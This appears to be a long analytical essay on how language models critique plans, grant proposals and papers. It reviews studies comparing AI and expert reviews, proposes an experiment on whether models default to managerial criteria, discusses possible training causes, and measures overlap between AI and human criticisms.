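The council worked in three stages. First, the model wrote five complete reviews, as a cost analyst, an ethics assessor, a "tech evangelist", a methodological sceptic and an impact champion. Each role had a list of things to look for. For instance, the cost analyst looked for spending that the results wouldn't justify, and the evangelist looked for ideas that might transform a field. Next, the model ranked the reviews without being told which role had written each one. Finally, a chair (the same model) combined the reviews and rankings into one score and one explanation, giving less weight to comments that seemed anomalous.

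The council did no better than a single pass. It fully identified 14 per cent of the faults, against 15 per cent for the single pass, and including an impact champion left the rate for impact faults at 4 per cent. With the model's reasoning length set to medium, the council processed about eight times as much text and took nearly seven hours, against 34 minutes for the single-pass reviewer. The researchers stopped the council's run at the high setting after six hours, a quarter of the way through, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.

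The points about impact could have been lost at two stages. The impact champion may have read the whole 30,000-token proposal as poorly as the single reviewer did. Or the champion may have noticed the damage, and the chair may have dropped the comment, which only one of the five roles had made. The prompt told the chair to look out for minority views that raised valid concerns, but the rankings worked against such views. The judges scored only the final review, so their scores can't show which explanation is right.

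The council's scores were also unstable. When the researchers repeated the reviews, real differences between versions of the proposals accounted for only 11 per cent of the variation in the council's scores, compared with 14 per cent for the single pass and 50 per cent for the section-by-section system. The section-by-section system was also the harshest, by about 1.2 points on the six-point scale.

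### What the reviews talked about

Another part of the study is more relevant to which topics an AI reviewer raises. Two of the six proposals had each been reviewed by four experts. Thorne and colleagues split the expert and AI reviews into single claims, such as a remark on the travel budget, and asked experienced EPSRC reviewers to judge 500 of them. The judges considered most of the AI claims valid. The AI and expert claims rarely contradicted each other, and most had no counterpart in the other set.

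The AI reviews tended to focus on detailed points of compliance, such as data governance, data-protection law and environmental sustainability, whereas the experts tended to write that the applicants had dealt with ethics adequately. The experts were judging whether the project as a whole deserved public money, and apparently considered such details too minor to raise with a funding panel. The table gives the share of claims on each topic.

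| Topic | AI claims (198) | Expert claims (302) |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, including methods, earlier work and risk | 27% | 48% |
| Funding | 20% | 13% |
| Impact | 18% | 17% |
| Competency | 13% | 10% |
| Ethics | 11% | 4% |
| Alignment | 6% | 4% |
| Timeline | 5% | 4% |

The AI reviews did focus more on money, which gives the claim some support. But this was partly a result of how the systems were designed. Resources and ethics were two of the four parts of the section-by-section review, and a cost analyst and an ethics assessor were two of the five members of the council. The shares also mix praise with criticism, and the researchers filtered the claims before anyone judged them.

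Compliance is also different from management. Data-protection rules exist to protect people who appear in the data, and Boltanski and Thévenot assign laws and official rules, as a kind of evidence, to the civic order. The model was within a percentage point or so of the experts on both timelines and impact, whereas a specifically managerial bent might have led it to dwell on timelines and neglect impact. The comparison better supports a complaint that many applicants would also make about human reviewers, that they go through the details and lose sight of the project.

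The AI reviews were also more negative. About 42 per cent of the claims in the single-pass reviews were criticisms, compared with 17 per cent of the experts' claims. The judges tended to agree more with praise than with criticism, and this difference was larger for the AI reviews than for the experts'. The judges often agreed with the council's comments, but more than half of those comments were positive, which may partly explain the agreement.

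The whole study is limited as evidence of the criteria models use by default, and adding more proposals wouldn't change that. The prompt contained the funder's guidelines and the call for proposals, so the model was applying standards it had been given, including standards for managing resources. The study also used one small model, and its detection rates are a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 would catch.

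Stronger models have reviewed scientific papers, which report finished work and therefore have no budget or timeline to criticise. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) gave 300 papers from a machine-learning conference to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, and grouped the weaknesses listed by the models and the human reviewers into 14 themes. The models complained more often than the human reviewers that a paper didn't compare its method with existing ones, and less often about computing costs.

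Another result from paper reviews better fits the worry that models apply narrow managerial norms. *Mind the Blind Spots* (2025) compares the topics that models and experts focus on, and finds that all the models it covers paid too little attention to novelty when they listed weaknesses. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) applies similar coding to newer systems and again finds that people criticise a lack of novelty more than models do. Originality is probably the closest thing in a paper review to the inspired order. But "novel" here means new compared with the published literature, and a model may miss a lack of novelty because it doesn't know that literature well enough, however much it values new ideas.

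### Strategies and charity research

Outside research, the evidence consists of individual cases, one of which goes against the worry about narrow managerial norms. In *Reviewing a strategy with an LLM*, the model reported more than the missing testing plan. It questioned whether the strategy's policies followed from its diagnosis, which Rumelt would have checked first. It pointed out that the strategy drew on cases where such policies had succeeded and ignored cases where they had gone badly. It found no evidence for the statement that senior engineers spent a lot of time debating architecture. It also argued against some of the strategy's targets on the grounds that they were arbitrary.

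This is a single counterexample, and the prompt strongly influenced it. The engineer had asked for unsubstantiated claims, and an arbitrary goal is one. The strategy also had separate parts for exploring the problem, diagnosing it and setting policy, which made it natural to look for gaps between them. The case shows that a model can criticise a plan's reasoning when asked to, but a bare request for feedback on the same strategy might have produced the checklist.

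GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) is broader in scope. GiveWell researches charity programmes and directs large grants to them. Between May and September 2025, its staff asked three models to criticise its research on six kinds of programme. The documents were research reports that inform grants, so they are somewhere between a scientific paper and a plan.

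Most of the criticisms that GiveWell's staff considered worth pursuing were about evidence and side effects. One was that better housing might explain part of the fall in deaths that GiveWell credits to bed nets. Another was that malnourished children enter treatment when their weight is at its lowest, so some would have gained weight anyway. A third was that free chlorine for drinking water might weaken local officials' incentive to build a piped supply. A criticism about fairness was that routine immunisation misses the children at highest risk, so a malaria vaccine delivered that way would miss them too. In GiveWell's examples, none of the criticisms was about whether the people receiving a programme had wanted it or had any say in it.

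That omission is suggestive, but the prompt and the staff's later selection could also have kept out questions about consent. The prompt listed six categories of criticism, including the quality of the evidence, implementation problems and overlooked factors, and the models had to select points partly by their effect on cost-effectiveness. The staff then picked the points that mattered for their own decisions.

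GiveWell's first approach was closer to a test of defaults. Staff gave a model a published report and simply asked for critiques. They got points that the report already discussed, academic objections that made no difference to cost-effectiveness, and speculation. None of these was a demand for indicators and named owners. Perhaps the model reviewed the report as an academic referee would because it was a research report. If models match their criticism to the genre of the text, the tenants' page might get a different kind of review from a grant application, and results from one would be weak evidence about the other.

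Other tests of AI reviewers don't report what the reviewers criticised. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a system that compared proposals in pairs more than a thousand times and wrote a reason for each result. The system matched the lab's generalist reviewers at identifying the projects the lab had funded. The lab says it also raised considerations the reviewers had missed, but doesn't specify them. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had models score 2,267 UK applications, but scores alone don't show what the models criticised.

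In *Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models an urban planning exam and found them persistently weak at resolving conflicts between values, such as equity and efficiency. A reviewer who can't weigh such values might criticise whatever is easy to check instead. But the exam tests knowledge and reasoning about planning, which is a different task from critiquing an actual plan.

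No published study appears to have collected models' criticisms of strategies, policies or charity plans and sorted them by type. For those documents, the claim that models apply managerial criteria by default rests on anecdotes and on an analogy with grant reviewing, where the funder supplies the criteria. Anyone could start by sorting the full model output that GiveWell has put online for all six programmes.

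### The missing experiment

A proper test would need plans from several traditions. Researchers could collect 24 plans, four from each of six settings where different orders of worth prevail: a members' assembly, a small business, an engineering department, a village association, an arts group and a publicity campaign. They would add a budget and some indicators to two randomly chosen plans in each setting and make sure the other two had neither. A model that recommended indicators only for plans without them might just be responding to a gap, but recommending more for plans that already had them would suggest a habit.

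The prompt should not name any evaluation standards. "What are the main weaknesses of this plan?" is about as neutral as a request can be, though the word "plan" may suggest project management. More than one wording is needed because *LLM-as-evaluator in Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) found that models' assessments of business texts varied with the phrasing of the prompt, the context, the sampling and the choice of model. With four models, three wordings and two runs of each, 24 plans would yield 576 AI reviews. Each run should start in a fresh session so that stored information about a user can't affect the review.

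People would answer the same question about the same plans. Each plan could have twelve reviewers: four programme officers, four people from the setting that produced it and four from one of the other settings. That makes 288 human reviews. The reviewers would have to write under supervision, because otherwise some would paste the plan into a chatbot and the human reviews would include some written by models.

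Every reviewer should list the same number of criticisms, because models write much longer lists than people. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a GPT model's reviews of scientific papers contained a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 in human reviews. The model seemed to cover far more of the points that human reviewers had raised, but most of its lead disappeared after an adjustment for length. Listing ten criticisms in order of importance would be manageable for a person reviewing a short plan, and it would show which concerns a model prioritises. For example, a model that can raise consent as its thirtieth point but never puts it in the top ten gives it a low priority.

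Coders would then assign each criticism to an order of worth without knowing who had made it. Models have a recognisable style, so someone would first have to rewrite all the criticisms in the same plain form. The coding could build on Justifications Analysis, which Ylä-Anttila and Luhtakallio (2016) developed to classify moral arguments in public debates, using a typology drawn from Boltanski and Thévenot. They designed it for arguments about the common good, so it would need some adaptation to handle a list of faults in a kitchen plan.

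Coding the criticisms would be the hardest part. "Nobody is responsible for the keys" might be an industrial complaint about a missing owner or a domestic one about whom the neighbours trust, so reviewers would have to add a few words on why each point matters. A criticism that draws on two orders could count as half in each, and remarks about spelling would go into a separate category. Coders should also record separately whether a point is managerial, because the industrial order is wider than managerial norms. It includes criticisms that require no management training, such as "The oven is too small for sixty meals."

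The experiment is feasible. The 864 reviews would contain 8,640 criticisms, and at a minute each a coder would need 144 hours. Two coders should code the reviews independently, since low agreement between them would mean that the categories are too vague to use. A model could do the coding more cheaply, but if models do lean towards managerial standards, it might classify a neighbour's worry about trust as "unclear accountability" and hide the difference that the experiment is meant to detect.

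Counting criticisms doesn't show how much each one affects the final verdict. To measure that, the researchers could borrow the head-to-head format from Stanford Impact Labs. They would write two versions of the kitchen plan, one with a budget but no quorum for the weekly meeting and the other with a quorum but no budget, and ask each reviewer which is better. If the models nearly always preferred the version with the budget and the tenants split evenly, the models would be giving the budget more weight than the tenants do.

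### Measuring the spread of criticisms

The experiment compares reviewers by the effective number of criteria, which measures how widely their criticisms are spread over the six orders. This is better than counting the orders that appear at least once, because that count would give an order with one passing remark the same weight as an order with a dozen serious criticisms. The effective number is *e* raised to the power of the Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the order of a randomly chosen criticism is. The entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all the orders, where *p* is the share of criticisms in a given order, ln is the natural logarithm, and an order with no criticisms contributes zero. The effective number equals 1 if every criticism belongs to one order and 6 if the criticisms are spread evenly over all six.

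In an example with invented figures, two runs of one model on the kitchen plan produce 20 criticisms, and two reviews by tenants produce another 20.

| Order | Model: criticisms | Model: −*p* ln *p* | Tenants: criticisms | Tenants: −*p* ln *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial | 16 | 0.179 | 6 | 0.361 |
| Civic | 1 | 0.150 | 4 | 0.322 |
| Domestic | 1 | 0.150 | 4 | 0.322 |
| Market | 1 | 0.150 | 3 | 0.285 |
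| Inspired | 1 | 0.150 | 2 | 0.230 |
| Fame | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.150 |
| Sum (entropy) | 20 | 0.778 | 20 | 1.670 |
| Effective number | | 2.2 | | 5.3 |

The model's criticisms cover five orders and the tenants' cover six, but the effective numbers are much further apart, at 2.2 and 5.3, because four-fifths of the model's criticisms are of one kind. The effective number doesn't show which kind that is. A reviewer with 16 civic criticisms and one in each of four other orders would also get 2.2, so the industrial share (80 per cent for the model, 30 per cent for the tenants) has to appear alongside it.

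The measure also needs to be reported separately for single reviewers and for pools. If six neighbours each care about a different order and nothing else, each scores 1 but the pool scores 6. A model that always divides its criticisms as the tenants do in the table scores 5.3 on a single run, and six of its runs pooled also score 5.3.

The choice of categories matters just as much. Applying the same formula to the seven topics in the EPSRC comparison gives 6.1 for the AI claims and 4.7 for the expert claims, out of a possible 7. By this measure the AI reviews were more varied, the opposite of what we would expect if models critiqued documents through a narrower set of norms than experts do. But the experts score low mainly because almost half of their claims fall under "clarity", a category that covers both research methods and prose style. Finer categories would probably raise the experts'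 figure by more than the models'. The topics also come from the funder's own criteria, so the comparison can't detect kinds of judgement that those criteria leave out.

The most revealing comparison in the missing experiment would be between settings. If industrial points made up 80 per cent of a model's criticisms of the engineering department's plan but 30 per cent of its criticisms of the village association's, the model would be adapting its standards to the document. If they made up 80 per cent for both plans, but only 30 per cent of the villagers' own criticisms, that would supply the evidence now lacking for the worry that models apply default criteria.

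## Why might a model lean towards managerial standards?

No study has yet shown that models review plans by managerial norms when the prompt names no standard, so this tendency may be weak or absent. Possible causes are still worth examining because models show consistent preferences about management when people ask them for business advice, and researchers have traced some of their other habits to particular stages of training.

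### Advice on strategy

In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) put seven common business dilemmas to ChatGPT, Claude and other models. The models mostly told firms to make their products distinctive instead of selling a standard good, to use technology to help workers instead of replacing them, and to put the long term before the short term. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* that the study covered seven models and 15,000 simulations.

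A good adviser's answers should vary with the company, but the models' answers seldom did. Romasanta and colleagues found that better prompts and fuller descriptions of the company had "limited effect". Rogelberg reports that in many cases the preference also stayed the same when the model was asked to set out pros and cons first. ChatGPT sometimes declined to choose and recommended both options.

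These preferences are management fashions, which differ from managerial norms. An adviser can tell the tenants to be distinctive and think long term without asking them for a KPI, and favouring the long term may even conflict with demanding results by 30 June. Choosing between two strategies is also a different task from criticising a plan, because the researcher has already decided which considerations to include. The study therefore supports the more general claim that models have preferences about management that the prompt didn't supply and that the details of a case don't easily shift.

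The strength of those opinions is harder to judge. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models asked to pick evenly from a set of options chose the same one in more than 94 per cent of calls. A model with only a slight lean towards distinctive products might also recommend them nearly every time, so thousands of repetitions show that a lean is consistent, but not that it is strong. Researchers could measure strength better by making the other option steadily more attractive. For example, they could describe a cement company with the lowest costs in its region and customers who care only about price, and record how strong the case for competing on price must become before the model changes its advice.

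In a smaller experiment for *Exploring Bias and Flexibility in LLM Strategic Decision-Making*, Choi wrote six scenarios based on the history of the carmaker Tesla and presented them to models with and without the company's name. The models chose technological leadership too often overall, but naming the company did change their choices. Perhaps the name led them to rely partly on what people have written about Tesla instead of only on the facts of the scenario.

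### Marks for chief executives

Appraising staff is a managerial task, and a model's ratings can be compared with a long record of human ones. Human managers tend to bunch their ratings around the middle of the scale and almost never use the bottom. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) asked GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executives of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. On a five-point scale from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding", the model gave about 60 per cent of them the middle mark.

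The researchers then told the model to give the lowest mark to the worst fifth of executives. It gave that mark to 0.2 per cent, about one-hundredth of the share the researchers had asked for. When the model rated executives in groups of five, the share rose to only 0.8 per cent.

Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model picked up this leniency from its training text, because people writing about business leaders tend to be positive and avoid harsh verdicts. They didn't test that explanation, but two further experiments show that the leniency depends on the task. In one, the model rated job applications that another copy of it had written to five set levels of quality. When it rated five at a time, with the same kind of instruction about fifths, it put close to 20 per cent in each category. In the other, it rated online workers who had typed out text from hard-to-read images. It was given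 each worker's score on one page, along with the average and spread for all workers. Its leniency disappeared when it was told to sort the workers into fifths. Human raters in the original version of that experiment, marking out of 100, gave almost 10 points more when they knew that the mark would set the worker's bonus, but the same information didn't change the model's marks.

The inherited habit was therefore strongest where the model had the least information. The tenants' page, given with only a request for criticism, is a similar case because there is no agreed standard and there are no other plans to compare it with. If models have default criteria, those criteria should show up more clearly there than in a grant review, where the funder's guidelines provide a standard.

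The study is about people, though, and the rating scale came from the prompt. Leniency is also hard to reconcile with the idea of a reviewer who finds something missing from every plan, and with the AI grant reviews that were more critical than the experts' reviews. "Models copy managers" is too loose an explanation because it could account for both generous marks and fault-finding. A useful explanation has to include which human writing the model copies and when it does so.

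### Business writing in the training text

The most obvious possible explanation is the training data. Written criticism of plans probably comes disproportionately from organisations that keep records, such as funders, government departments, consultancies and business schools. A neighbour who thinks a planned kitchen will upset the woman on the third floor is more likely to say so in conversation than to write it down. A model could therefore learn that critics of plans ask for budgets, even if most of the criticism people make is about something else.

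Romasanta and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the strategic advice, which they think reflects popular online discussion more than established theory. As Rogelberg describes their explanation, models pick up the good or bad associations of words, so "augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" sounds dated. Researchers could test this by describing each option without its label. If models recommended "sell the same product more cheaply" much more often than "commoditization", the word itself would explain much of their reluctance to recommend the strategy.

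Models can also exaggerate what they copy. In the newsvendor problem, a seller must order stock before knowing how much customers will buy. People typically order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one, and they adjust their orders towards the latest sales figures. Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, found that models repeated the ordering error and adjusted towards recent sales significantly more than people did. If the same thing happened with reviews, a model's reviews could contain more requests for indicators than those of the programme officers whose writing it had learned from, so the model would show a managerial lean even when compared with them.

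No one appears to have traced a managerial criticism to particular training documents, but researchers have done this for another habit. Models asked for fiction often write stories with a character called Elias and a lighthouse. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced the pattern to 3,053 stories in the post-training data of one open model, a tiny amount of text compared with the web. By analogy, a few thousand sample reviews written to one template could affect a model's criticism more than all the consultancy reports in its earlier training data. Researchers can look for such a template only where a developer has published the training data.

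### Raters who like the familiar

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the people who rate answers during post-training have a "typicality bias", meaning that they prefer text that looks familiar. The argument draws on psychological findings that people tend to like things they have encountered often and to trust statements that are easy to read.

The test used HelpSteer, a public collection of answers rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. The researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and measured how probable, or typical, each answer was according to two base models (models without post-training). Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated weight on typicality was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with the other, each with a margin of 0.07, so chance is a very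 unlikely explanation. Some of the effect may be reasonable, however, because a conventional answer can be easier to follow than an equally correct but unusual one.

A small bias of this kind can have a large effect on the finished model. *Verbalized Sampling* treats a rater's score as the true usefulness of an answer plus *α* times the logarithm of its probability under the base model, where *α* is the weight on typicality. Training raises the score but also penalises the model for moving away from the base model, with a strength called *β*. Under the best solution to that problem, the probability of an answer is proportional to

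*p*<sup>*γ*</sup> × *e*<sup>*u*/*β*</sup>, with *γ* = 1 + *α*/*β*,

where *p* is the answer's original probability and *u* its usefulness. If several answers are equally useful, the second factor is the same for all of them and only *p*<sup>*γ*</sup> matters. Since *γ* is greater than 1, answers that were already likely gain at the expense of the rest.

The formula itself doesn't favour management. If base models most often criticised plans for lacking a quorum, post-training would produce more complaints about quorums. But managerial criticism may have an advantage because it is much the same for every plan, whereas civic and domestic criticism depends on the place. Suppose a base model's main criticism of the kitchen plan is "no budget" 40 per cent of the time, and the other 60 per cent is split equally among six local points, such as the keys, the quorum and the older residents. With *γ*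 set at 3 and all seven points equally useful, these invented figures give the following results.

| Main criticism | Before | Probability cubed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| No budget | 40% | 0.064 | 91% |
| Six local points together | 60% (10% each) | 6 × 0.001 = 0.006 | 9% |

Managerial criticism goes from a minority of the first points to nearly all of them, even though no rater preferred it for being managerial. The example is simplified because it treats each criticism as a whole reply. A review that lists ten points could still include all seven criticisms, so the effect should be clearest in what a model puts first.

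The formula has this effect only if raters find the competing answers about equally good. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, provide some evidence that this is common. They studied 10,794 comparisons from LMArena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, and kept only questions that didn't depend on technical accuracy. Users had picked a winner in 79 per cent of cases. But when two annotators reread 50 of the comparisons, they judged both answers acceptable more than 92 per cent of the time. Users also seemed to have conflicting reasons for their choices, with some preferring detail and others brevity. If such tastes roughly cancel out over many raters, a mild preference for the familiar, shared by most of them, could decide the outcome.

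*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* argues that the training penalty for moving away from the base model makes the trained model overweight majority opinion. Under the usual method, the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers one to the other. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a review that asks for targets and 40 per cent prefer one that asks about consent. The odds are 1.5, and their logarithm is about 0.41. The formula above divides this by *β*. If *β* is 0.1, the result is about 4.1, and training multiplies the model's original odds of asking for targets by *e* to that power, or nearly 60. A model that began evenly divided between the two reviews would end up asking for targets about 98 per cent of the time.

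A slim majority among raters could therefore produce a strong managerial lean even if typicality played no part. Changing the raters would address one of these problems, and changing the algorithm would address the other. Nobody seems to have asked raters which way they lean when they compare reviews of plans, so the answer is unknown.

Researchers also disagree about when the narrowing happens. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which training on example answers preserved variety and later training on preferences reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that some model families lose most of their variety at the earlier stage. It also reports that some models give more varied answers than the people they are meant to imitate, so narrowing isn't inevitable. This research mostly concerns stories, survey answers and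 general questions, so it doesn't establish that post-training narrows models' criticism of plans.

### Rubrics that define a good plan

Developers can also train a model on rubric scores, often assigned by another model. The trained model learns whatever the rubric rewards. The *HoWToBench* rubric for plans, which includes measurable objectives and quantifiable indicators, has five headings: objectives, feasibility, innovation, risks, and evaluation with feedback. The tenants' page might score some points for innovation but would do badly on the other four.

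The benchmark's rubric for plans has no heading for who agreed to the plan or who bears its burdens. Its rubric for contracts has a heading for balance and fairness, and its rubric for speeches includes whether the speaker has considered the audience. The omission fits the benchmark's definition of a plan as a text that sets out structured steps, timelines or objectives for reaching a specific goal. Under that definition, a plan meant mainly to let people decide things together hardly counts as a plan.

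Rubrics can influence a model before anyone scores its writing. *HoWToBench* collected human texts from the web, had a model score them against a rubric for each genre, and discarded any that scored below four out of five. A developer who filtered training data this way could exclude plans like the tenants'.

It is unclear how often anything like this happens in training. The benchmark's creators used the rubric for plans only as one of the scoring methods they compared with their own, and there is no sign that a developer has trained a model on it. Rubrics can also be less managerial. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for government policies that covers what protection affected people have and how the public benefits, as well as whether institutions can carry out their commitments. Each score has to rest on a specific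 provision in an official document, which makes scoring easier to check. But under a similar rule, the tenants would get no credit for trust between neighbours, because it doesn't appear on their page.

A model that does the scoring may add its own preferences. *BiasScope* (2026) lists biases found in one very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, when it judged answers. The model tended to favour formal language, specific detail and familiar techniques, all of which a review full of indicators and risk registers would contain. But it also tended to prefer simple, intuitive explanations to complex ones, which might favour the neighbour's remark about the keys. Much larger models may not share any of these biases.

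### Guidelines, and how models read them

A model's lean towards managerial standards may sometimes come from the institution that wrote the prompt, as may have happened in the grant study by Thorne and colleagues. If prompts were the whole cause, the lean should disappear when the prompt contains no guidelines. GiveWell asked for critiques without providing guidelines, and the responses didn't call for named owners, which weakly supports this view.

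However, models don't always apply the criteria they are given. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on models as judges of text. It cites work by Hu and colleagues in which models often relied on their own understanding of a criterion instead of the prompt's definition, and confused separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. Feuer and colleagues found that models also implicitly gave some criteria more weight than others.

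If this carries over to plans, rewording a guideline may affect a model's comments less than the author expects. For example, a housing charity could ask for comments on "accountability" and define it as the tenants' power to question and overrule whoever runs the kitchen. A model that used the usual business meaning instead would still criticize the plan for not naming someone responsible. Because the comment would appear under the right heading, the charity might not notice that the model had applied a different standard.

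This problem is probably smaller when the criterion is clear. Jia and colleagues gave models two answers and a stated preference, and asked which answer fitted the preference better. They concluded that models made poor use of these criteria and had biases of their own, yet GPT-4.1 chose correctly about 92 per cent of the time. A much smaller model they trained for the task reached 97 per cent. The criteria came from an analysis of the same two answers, which should make them easier to apply than a word like "accountability" in a policy. None of the answers was a review of a plan.

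A reviewer's lack of local knowledge could produce the same pattern without any bias towards management. A reader can tell from the tenants' page that it has no budget, but not that a neighbour already cooks for two widowers. A person who had never visited the estate might write a similar review to the model's, and both might do better with a page of background. The strategic-advice study gives some reason to doubt that background would help the model, because fuller descriptions of the company barely changed the models' choices. However, it tested which of two options models recommended, not which points they raise in a review.

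### People who ask for business help

Users may also shape the default. If most people who ask a chatbot to review a plan work in offices, they will usually welcome its request for a timeline, and a developer who trains on users' ratings will reinforce such requests. The resulting default could suit the average user and still be wrong for the tenants.

There is little evidence on who asks for reviews of plans. Jia and colleagues selected for creative and everyday questions in the LMArena sample, so their finding that creative writing and literature was the largest topic, at 18 per cent of questions, doesn't show how common business requests are. The more relevant figure would be the share of business plans among the plans that people submit for criticism.

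### Telling the causes apart

Each explanation predicts a different result when somebody changes one part of the process and leaves the rest alone.

| Possible cause | State of the evidence | Change to make | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business writing in training text | Plausible, untested for plans | Remove post-training | The base model already asks for budgets and targets |
| Raters' liking for typical text | Tested on general answers, not on plans | Compare the model before and after preference training | Criticisms that were already common become more common |
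| A majority of raters with managerial tastes | Untested for plans | Use raters from tenants' and community groups | The favoured criticisms change |
| Rubrics used in training | Such rubrics exist, but their use in training is unknown | Add headings for consent and fairness, then retrain | The model raises those matters without a request |
| Institutions' prompts | Partly tested, mostly on other tasks | Remove the guidelines | The lean disappears |
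| No local knowledge | Untested | Add a page about the estate | More criticisms concern the people who live there |
| Business users | Untested | Train on ratings from other kinds of user | Requests for indicators become rarer |

The prompt is the easiest part to change. Researchers could submit the same kitchen plan labelled as a grant application, a strategy or a note from a tenants' association. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of control to study salary estimates, changing a job's title and keeping every other detail the same. If the label alone changed the criticism, a single figure for the model's "default" would be misleading.

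Testing how each training stage affects this tendency requires an open model whose developers have released versions from before and after each stage. A base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so researchers would give it the plan followed by a heading and let it continue the text. Because a heading like "Comments from the assessment panel" is likely to produce criticisms a funder would make, and "What the neighbours said" those of a neighbour, the test should use several headings and give every version of the model the same ones.

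Comparing how individual criticisms rank before and after fine-tuning would be especially informative. Among equally useful criticisms, a preference for typical text can make the most common one even more common, but it can't move the fifth most common to first. If "no budget" was already the most common criticism in the base model and fine-tuning only widened its lead, the training text and the preference for typical text would together explain the result. If it ranked much lower in the base model and first after fine-tuning, researchers should look instead at what the raters preferred and what the rubrics rewarded.

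## Do different models and AI-assisted reviewers raise the same points?

A second review of the kitchen plan mainly helps the tenants if it raises points the first one missed. If two chatbots both ask for a budget and a named owner, the second reply adds little, and the agreement may make the advice look better supported than it is. Researchers can measure agreement without deciding which criticisms count as managerial, so they have much more evidence about agreement than about models' default criteria. Nearly all of that evidence is about scientific papers, with a little about grant applications and apparently none about ordinary plans.

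### Counting shared problems

Critique overlap is the number of problems two reviews share, divided by the number of problems in the shorter list. If one review of the kitchen plan lists five problems, another lists eight, and two problems appear on both lists, the overlap is 2 ÷ 5, or 40 per cent. The overlap is therefore 100 per cent whenever the longer review includes every problem in the shorter one, even if it also raises many others.

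Other measures give very different figures for the same two reviews:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Critique overlap | 2 shared problems out of 5 on the shorter list | 40% |
| Share of the longer list that the other review covers | 2 out of 8 | 25% |
| Share of matching pairs | 2 out of 5 × 8 = 40 possible pairs | 5% |

The last measure pairs every problem on one list with every problem on the other and gives the percentage of pairs that match. It falls as lists get longer, even when the critique overlap stays at 40 per cent. Two lists of five with two problems in common have 2 matching pairs out of 25, or 8 per cent, while two lists of ten with four in common have 4 out of 100, or 4 per cent.

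Some overlap is also due to chance. Suppose a document has 50 equally noticeable problems, and one reviewer picks five of them at random while another picks eight. Each of the five has an 8 in 50 chance of being on the other list, so the expected overlap is 16 per cent. If a one-page plan had only 20 such problems, the expected overlap would be 40 per cent. Reviewers of a short plan would therefore overlap more than reviewers of a long paper even if they had no habits in common, so the normal overlap for papers can't be used as a benchmark for plans.

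### Three models and three experts on the same paper

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful comparison of AI and human criticisms. It covers 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, with up to three of the original human reviews for each. AI reviewers based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro received the same version of each paper that the human reviewers had read. They could open supplementary files and code and search the web, and each wrote up to five criticisms per paper under *Nature*'s six criteria. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms for correctness, significance and evidence.

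To find shared criticisms, another model compared 65,704 pairs of criticisms, with each pair taken from two reviews of the same paper. A pair matched only if both criticisms found the same fault in the same part of the paper. For example, a criticism of Figure 2 for missing error bars would not match a criticism of its colours. The model agreed with human labels on 93 per cent of 164 labelled pairs, and the researchers adjusted their estimates for its errors.

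About 21 per cent of the pairs of criticisms from two AI reviewers matched, compared with about 3 per cent of those from two people. This sevenfold difference exaggerates the contrast, because shorter lists produce higher shares and the AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms while the human ones averaged 8.8. Multiplying each share by the average length gives a rough number of matches per criticism, which is 0.9 for two AI reviewers and 0.3 for two people. By this estimate, the AI reviewers repeated each other about three times as much as people did.

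An AI reviewer raised 27.1 per cent of the criticisms in a given human review, only slightly more than the 25.8 per cent that a second human reviewer raised. An editor who replaced one of three human reviewers with a model would lose very little variety. Replacing all three would lose more, because the three AI reviewers together commented on the parts of the paper behind 83 per cent of the human criticisms but made the same criticism in only 46 per cent of cases.

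Of the AI criticisms, 26 per cent were points that no human reviewer had raised. The scientists judged 82 per cent of these new points correct, close to the 84 per cent for AI criticisms that a person had also made. Among the correct criticisms, the new ones were somewhat less likely to be highly significant (58 against 64 per cent). Adding one AI reviewer to a human panel could therefore widen the range of criticism, though a second and third would add much less.

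The AI reviewers may have raised similar points partly because of how the researchers set them up. All three received the same instructions and limit of five points, whereas editors often choose human reviewers for their different expertise. The limit also pushes reviewers towards the most prominent problems, which they are most likely to share.

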